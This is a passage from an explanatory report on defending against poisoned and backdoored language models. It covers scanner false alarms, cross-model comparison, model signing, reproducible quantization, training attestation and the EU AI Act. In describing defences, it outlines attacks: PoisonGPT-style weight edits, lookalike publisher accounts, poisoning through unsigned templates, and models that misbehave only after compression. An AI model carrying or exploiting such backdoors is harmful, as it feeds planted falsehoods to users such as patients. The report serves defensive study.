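The same scanner is nearly useless as a final verdict in the first case but quite helpful in the second. Checking medical claims against a knowledge graph had the same weakness.

For half of the alarms across the whole hub to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 100,000. Microsoft's test on 13 clean models is far too small to measure a rate that low. A hub could instead run a second scanner on everything the first one flags. If the second scanner had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, about 30 true alarms and 327 false ones would remain. Two scanners that react to the same harmless quirk, such as repetitive output, would remove far fewer false alarms.

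If the scanner catches 95% of tampering, a model from the group of unknown accounts that passes the scan has about a one in 2,000 chance of being poisoned, down from one in 100. A pass leaves the odds almost unchanged for tampering the scanner can't detect, such as a false fact without a trigger.

### Comparing answers from several models

Comparing a model's answers with those of other models avoids some of these limits. It needs no access to the weights, and it can reveal a falsehood that has no trigger. If the comparison runs while people use the product, it can also catch a backdoor when someone supplies the trigger, which a scan before release may never do.

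The method works only if the other models don't make the same mistake, and separate models share mistakes more often than chance would predict. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models on two public collections of multiple-choice results. On Helm, which had 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% by chance. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance.

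Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on more errors. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies, so today's best models may share more mistakes than those in the study. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

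This overlap makes poison easier to find in some ways and harder in others. Suppose two clean models each get 10% of 10,000 questions wrong, and when both are wrong, they choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The table compares a case in which their errors are unrelated with one in which both are wrong on 6% of the questions.

| | Errors unrelated | Errors overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Both models wrong | 100 | 600 |
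| Same wrong answer from both | 60 | 360 |
| Different answers | 1,840 | 1,040 |

The overlap hides six times as many ordinary errors but also produces fewer disagreements for staff to investigate. A planted falsehood would usually stand out either way, unless the attacker chose one that many models already repeat or planted it in web text that several developers collect.

The larger difficulty is again the number of harmless alarms. In the earlier hypothetical case, each product gave an average of four planted answers per 10,000 queries. Staff would have to find those four among more than 1,000 ordinary disagreements. Grouping the disagreements by subject would help, since a false dose would cause the same conflict every time someone asked about that drug.

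Using one model to grade another has a related weakness. Kim and colleagues found that a model judging weaker models overstated their accuracy, because it marked wrong answers as correct when it would have made the same mistakes. The effect was especially strong for models from the same company. A poisoned model grading a closely related model could therefore mark as correct the falsehood that the test was meant to find.

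Abtahi and colleagues propose a system for health care, called MEDLEY (Medical Ensemble Diagnostic system with Leveraged Diversity), that leaves the judgement to people. In one version, radiologists would review cases where a model's current release disagrees with its two previous releases or with other vendors' models, looking for a pattern in a particular group of patients. In another, clinicians would compare the advice of GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and specialised medical models. The researchers describe all of these arrangements as theoretical and unvalidated, and have not assessed the computing costs or whether hospitals could run them.

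Comparing three successive releases of a model would reveal a backdoor introduced in the latest one, but not a backdoor present in all three. Products from different vendors may also share a base model, and therefore any backdoor in it. A hospital would need to know where each model came from before choosing models to check one another.

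## Signing models and recording their origin

A hospital that wants to know where a model came from usually has only an account name and the uploader's description. A digital signature gives better evidence, though only about part of the model's origin. In June 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a common format for signing models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that the format lets users check that a model came from the expected source and that nobody has changed it since.

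### How signing works

The format relies on cryptographic hashes, the same short fingerprints that DoorDash uses to check its model files. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. Signing and checking take five steps:

1. The publisher's program computes a hash for every file in the release, including the weights and the configuration files.
2. It writes a list, called a manifest, that pairs each file's name with its hash.
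3. It signs the manifest with a private key that only the publisher holds. The manifest and signature go into a separate file, so the model's own files stay as they were.
4. The user's program checks the signature on the manifest with the publisher's public key.
5. It hashes the downloaded files again and compares the results with the manifest.

Suppose a toy release has a weights file containing only "abc" and a template file containing only "hello". After the publisher signs it, someone changes the "h" to "H", which alters one byte. The table shows the first eight characters of each real SHA-256 hash.

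| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash of the downloaded file | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, still "abc" | ba7816bf | ba7816bf | Match |
| Template, now "Hello" | 2cf24dba | 185f8db3 | No match |

If an attacker changes a signed model file, its SHA-256 hash no longer matches the one in the manifest, and the check fails. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. The attacker could put the new hash into the manifest, but the old signature would no longer be valid, and making a new signature requires the publisher's private key.

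Publishers sometimes lose their signing keys or let them leak. In *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the open-source signing project Sigstore describes its alternative to having publishers keep their own keys. The publisher logs in with an existing account, such as one at Google or GitHub, and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. A public log, which allows new entries but no deletions, records the signing. A publisher that watches the log can notice if a rogue employee or an intruder signs a model in its name.

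Signing a model and checking its signature take little computing power compared with training the model, because most of the work is reading each file once to compute its hash.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key or account signed these exact files. It doesn't show that the signer was honest, that the training data was clean, or that nobody had altered the weights before signing. Google (2025) says users can trust a signed model "[a]ssuming the training infrastructure is trustworthy and not compromised".

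An attacker who uploads a copy of a model under a similar publisher name, such as PoisonGPT's "EleuterAI", can validly sign it with their own account. The check fails only if the user specifies EleutherAI as the expected signer. A user who copies the expected name from the lookalike page will see the check succeed for the wrong publisher. If the real publisher never signed its release, the user has no genuine signature to look for.

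Signing works best when someone other than the publisher, such as an intruder at the hub, alters a file after release. It would have done little against the Mir2k account, which made its own files malicious after publishing them and could have signed the new versions too. To guard against that, a company has to keep the manifest of the version it approved and reject every other version, even one with a valid signature.

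The manifest also has to cover every file that affects the answers. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through templates and settings that succeeds when the publisher has signed only the weights. Signing the whole release and checking it whenever the model runs would prevent the attack, but according to the paper, this is rare on open hubs.

If someone poisons a model before the publisher signs it, every signature check still succeeds. Users can be sure only that they have the same weights as everyone else. The signature becomes useful once someone discovers the poison, because it identifies the publisher and the exact release.

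### Fine-tuned, merged and compressed copies

Any change to the weights changes the hash, so a developer who fine-tunes all of a signed model's weights, merges it with another model or quantizes it creates files that the original signature doesn't cover. An adapter leaves the base model's file unchanged, so that file still passes its check, but the adapter needs its own signature. The developer can sign the new files, which proves who made the copy but not which model it came from.

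This gap affects many people who run models on their own computers, since they mostly use quantized copies made by volunteers. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) asked whether an outsider could check such a copy by repeating the quantization and comparing hashes. They examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. None recorded everything needed for this check, because none described the software environment the uploader had used.

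The environment matters because computers round numbers. A program may round after multiplying and again after adding or subtracting, or only once at the end, depending on the processor and how the software was compiled. Suppose it keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.05 × 1.05 − 1.10. The exact product is 1.1025. If the program rounds that to 1.10 before subtracting, the answer is 0. If it rounds only at the end, the answer is 0.0025. Quantization uses calculations like this to choose a scale for each small block of weights, and a tiny difference can change the scale. Two honest people can therefore quantize the same model and get files with different hashes.

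The result of zero out of 198 reflects missing records, and many of the files may still be reproducible. Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories, and seven came out identical on a standard PC processor when they supplied the missing compiler setting and, for some models, the exact compression recipe. They also found a setting that gave matching results on all the platforms they tested and raised perplexity by only 0.06%. As of September 2026, llama.cpp, the widely used program they studied, did not use this setting by default.

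Checking only a random sample of the file is cheaper, but it works poorly against a small edit. If an attacker alters m blocks and a checker recomputes a fraction f of all blocks, the chance of finding at least one altered block is approximately

P = 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ

A model with 1.5 billion weights has about 5.9 million blocks of 256 weights. If the attacker alters ten blocks, a checker who recomputes 1% of the file has about a 10% chance of noticing. To have a 95% chance, the checker would need to recompute about 26% of the file. Liu and Tsai therefore prefer to reproduce the whole file.

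Even an exact match doesn't rule out every attack. Earlier researchers built models that behave normally at full precision and misbehave only after someone compresses them. Nobody tampers with the compression in that case, so repeating it produces the same harmful file. Liu and Tsai ran the code for one such attack on a small model and didn't get it to work, but the possibility is a good reason to test the compressed copy as well as the original.

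### Lists of ingredients

An AI bill of materials, named after manufacturers' parts lists, records what went into a model, such as its base model, training data and code. Sharif, who drafted a proposed internet standard for tracing models, says the two common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, record a model's ancestry without cryptographic proof. Publishers can sign the list, but even a signed list can be false if the publisher is dishonest.

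Writing such a list takes little effort, yet many uploaders leave out even the basic entries. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined the records of 1.92 million models on Hugging Face and found that 29.6% listed a base model and 7.1% listed training datasets. Some of the others have no base model because they were trained from scratch, but those models still have training data to list.

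For ordinary software, an outsider can often check the list by building the program again from its source code. Aguirre and Millet (2024) explain in *Verifiable Training of AI Models* that this fails for AI training because the same code and data can produce different weights each time, and repeating a large model's training is very expensive.

### Proving which data produced which weights

An alternative is to record the training as it happens. Mithril Security, the company behind PoisonGPT, built a tool called AICert to do this, with support from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI. Millet's *AICert v1.0* presents the tool as a response to the problem that PoisonGPT exposed.

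AICert uses a Trusted Platform Module, a security component available in most servers. The module holds a number, r, that other software can't set freely. Software can only extend it:

r(new) = H(r(old) ‖ h)

Here h is the hash of the next item, H is the hash function, and the bars join the two numbers end to end. The computer adds its startup software first, and later the training code, the data and the finished weights. Changing any item, or the order of the items, gives a different final number. The module signs that number with a key that an outsider can't copy. Anyone who has the code and data can hash them and confirm that they match the certificate.

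Such a certificate would expose a PoisonGPT-style edit made after training, because the edited weights would no longer match the certificate. False medical articles in the training data would go undetected, because the certificate would correctly show that the model came from that data. If someone later found the false articles, investigators could use the certificates to identify the models trained on that dataset.

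Aguirre and Millet write at one point that a checker could confirm that fine-tuning introduced no backdoor, but the method doesn't support that claim. They also acknowledge that the project doesn't detect poisoned datasets or models, and Mithril Security's *Welcome to AICert!* leaves the inspection of code and data to users and the community. In Goldwasser and colleagues' theorem, the attacker uses the agreed code and data and tampers only with the random numbers, so a proof of training would also have to establish where those numbers came from.

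Mithril reports that AICert doesn't slow training, so the main burdens are inspecting the data and accepting the tool's restrictions. The 2024 version supports only fine-tuning on Microsoft's Azure cloud with publicly available data, and no outside party had audited it. Mithril warns against using it in production. Developers can't use it to certify a base model's original training, when text planted on the web would enter the model.

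### Adoption on hubs

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the chip company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. A badge marks the signed models, and users can download the signature and check it themselves. The badge appears, for example, on a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. The check uses NVIDIA's certificate, so it proves that NVIDIA published the copy, but users have to trust NVIDIA that the model is Meta's.

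OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) also lists Kaggle, Google's site for sharing data and models, as an adopter of the format, but it describes only a prototype. In the prototype, the hub automatically signed each upload with the uploader's account, so publishers had nothing extra to do. This would make a fake Meta account easier to spot if users checked the name and not just the word "signed".

*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, April 2025) reported that neither Kaggle nor Hugging Face gave any indication that an uploaded model matched the one its developer had trained. No one seems to have published how many of Hugging Face's three million models are signed.

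A signature protects users only if someone checks it. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) found that publishers had begun to sign models but that companies still had to set up the checks by hand. The software company Red Hat distributes a tool that checks a model's signature before a server starts using the model.

Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, looked for checks of a model's origin in 1,156 Python files from 817 public projects. All the files used models that the security company Protect AI had flagged as unsafe. The researchers searched for recurring patterns in the code, and none of the patterns they found verified a model's origin. Their method could miss a rare check, and some companies may inspect models before the code loads them.

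### Finding and warning users

The same study gives the best available picture of what a recall would involve. Nguyen and colleagues traced 16,977 flagged models, most of which were flagged because opening the file could run hidden code, not because the model gave false answers. They found references to these models in 5,040 GitHub code repositories and 1,239 Hugging Face applications, and found another 419 models listed as based on one of them. Some of these references are harmless, since the most frequently mentioned model is one Hugging Face made for software tests.

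One flagged model, which classifies the tone of a text, had over 655,000 downloads. It appeared in 449 repositories and 82 applications, and developers had fine-tuned it into 24 other models. Only four of those 24 had moved to a safer file format, and Hugging Face's scanners had not examined most of the 24. The warning appeared on the original model's page, where someone using a derived copy had little reason to look.

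A hub could write to the uploaders of all 419 declared descendants, but it can't identify descendants whose uploaders didn't name the parent model. If each uploader names the parent with probability q, a warning sent by tracing declared parents reaches a share qᵍ of the models in generation g. If q were 60%, the warning would reach 60% of the first generation, 36% of the second and about 8% of the fifth.

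In the earlier hypothetical case, 200 products together produced 240 wrong decisions a day. If a warning reached 60% of them and all of those switched models at once, the other 80 would still produce 96 a day. In practice, switching would take time; DoorDash expected to need six months to replace one embedded model.

A signature doesn't warn users that a model has been found to be poisoned either. Sigstore designed its signatures to remain verifiable after the short-lived certificate expires, so a signed model still passes the check after someone has shown that it is poisoned. A hub could publish the hashes of known bad files to catch exact copies, such as the rigged model that stayed on Ollama, but a fine-tuned or quantized copy has a different hash. OpenSSF lists tools for tracing such copies among its future plans.

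Hubs can therefore warn some of the developers who built on a tampered model, but they cannot find all of them. They cannot reach people who hold private copies, or the customers of a product that runs on one. Those customers would learn of the problem only if the company behind the product knew which model it was using and chose to tell them, or if a law required it to.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

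The European Union's AI Act addresses poisoning directly, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's text of *Article 15* requires these systems to resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to change their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, their technical safeguards must include measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks on the training data (data poisoning) or on pre-trained components (model poisoning). A shared base model would be a pre-trained component.

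Article 15 doesn't mention signatures or bills of materials, so a company can choose its own methods as long as they suit the risk. It also covers only high-risk systems, which leaves out many products in this field. A tool that a school uses to grade pupils is high-risk, for example, but a history tutor that only answers questions, like the one in the PoisonGPT scenario, probably isn't.

The requirements have not taken effect. In July 2026, the European Union postponed them through an amending law that left the wording of Article 15 unchanged. There are now two start dates:

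| High-risk systems | Article 15 applies from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in listed areas, such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement | December 2, 2027 |
| Systems in products that already need an outside safety assessment under EU law, such as many medical devices | August 2, 2028 |

The National Law Review gives August 2, 2026 as the original date for the stand-alone systems. For the systems in regulated products, the European Commission may also limit parts of Article 15 where existing product law protects people at least as well. It has until August 2, 2027 to specify those cases.

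The amended Act also requires the original provider of an AI system to disclose known limitations and failures to any company that turns it into a high-risk system. This duty doesn't apply if the original provider clearly ruled out such a use.

Systems already in use when the rules start are mostly exempt. A credit-scoring system that a bank put into service in 2026 would come under Article 15 only if its design changed significantly after December 2, 2027. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.
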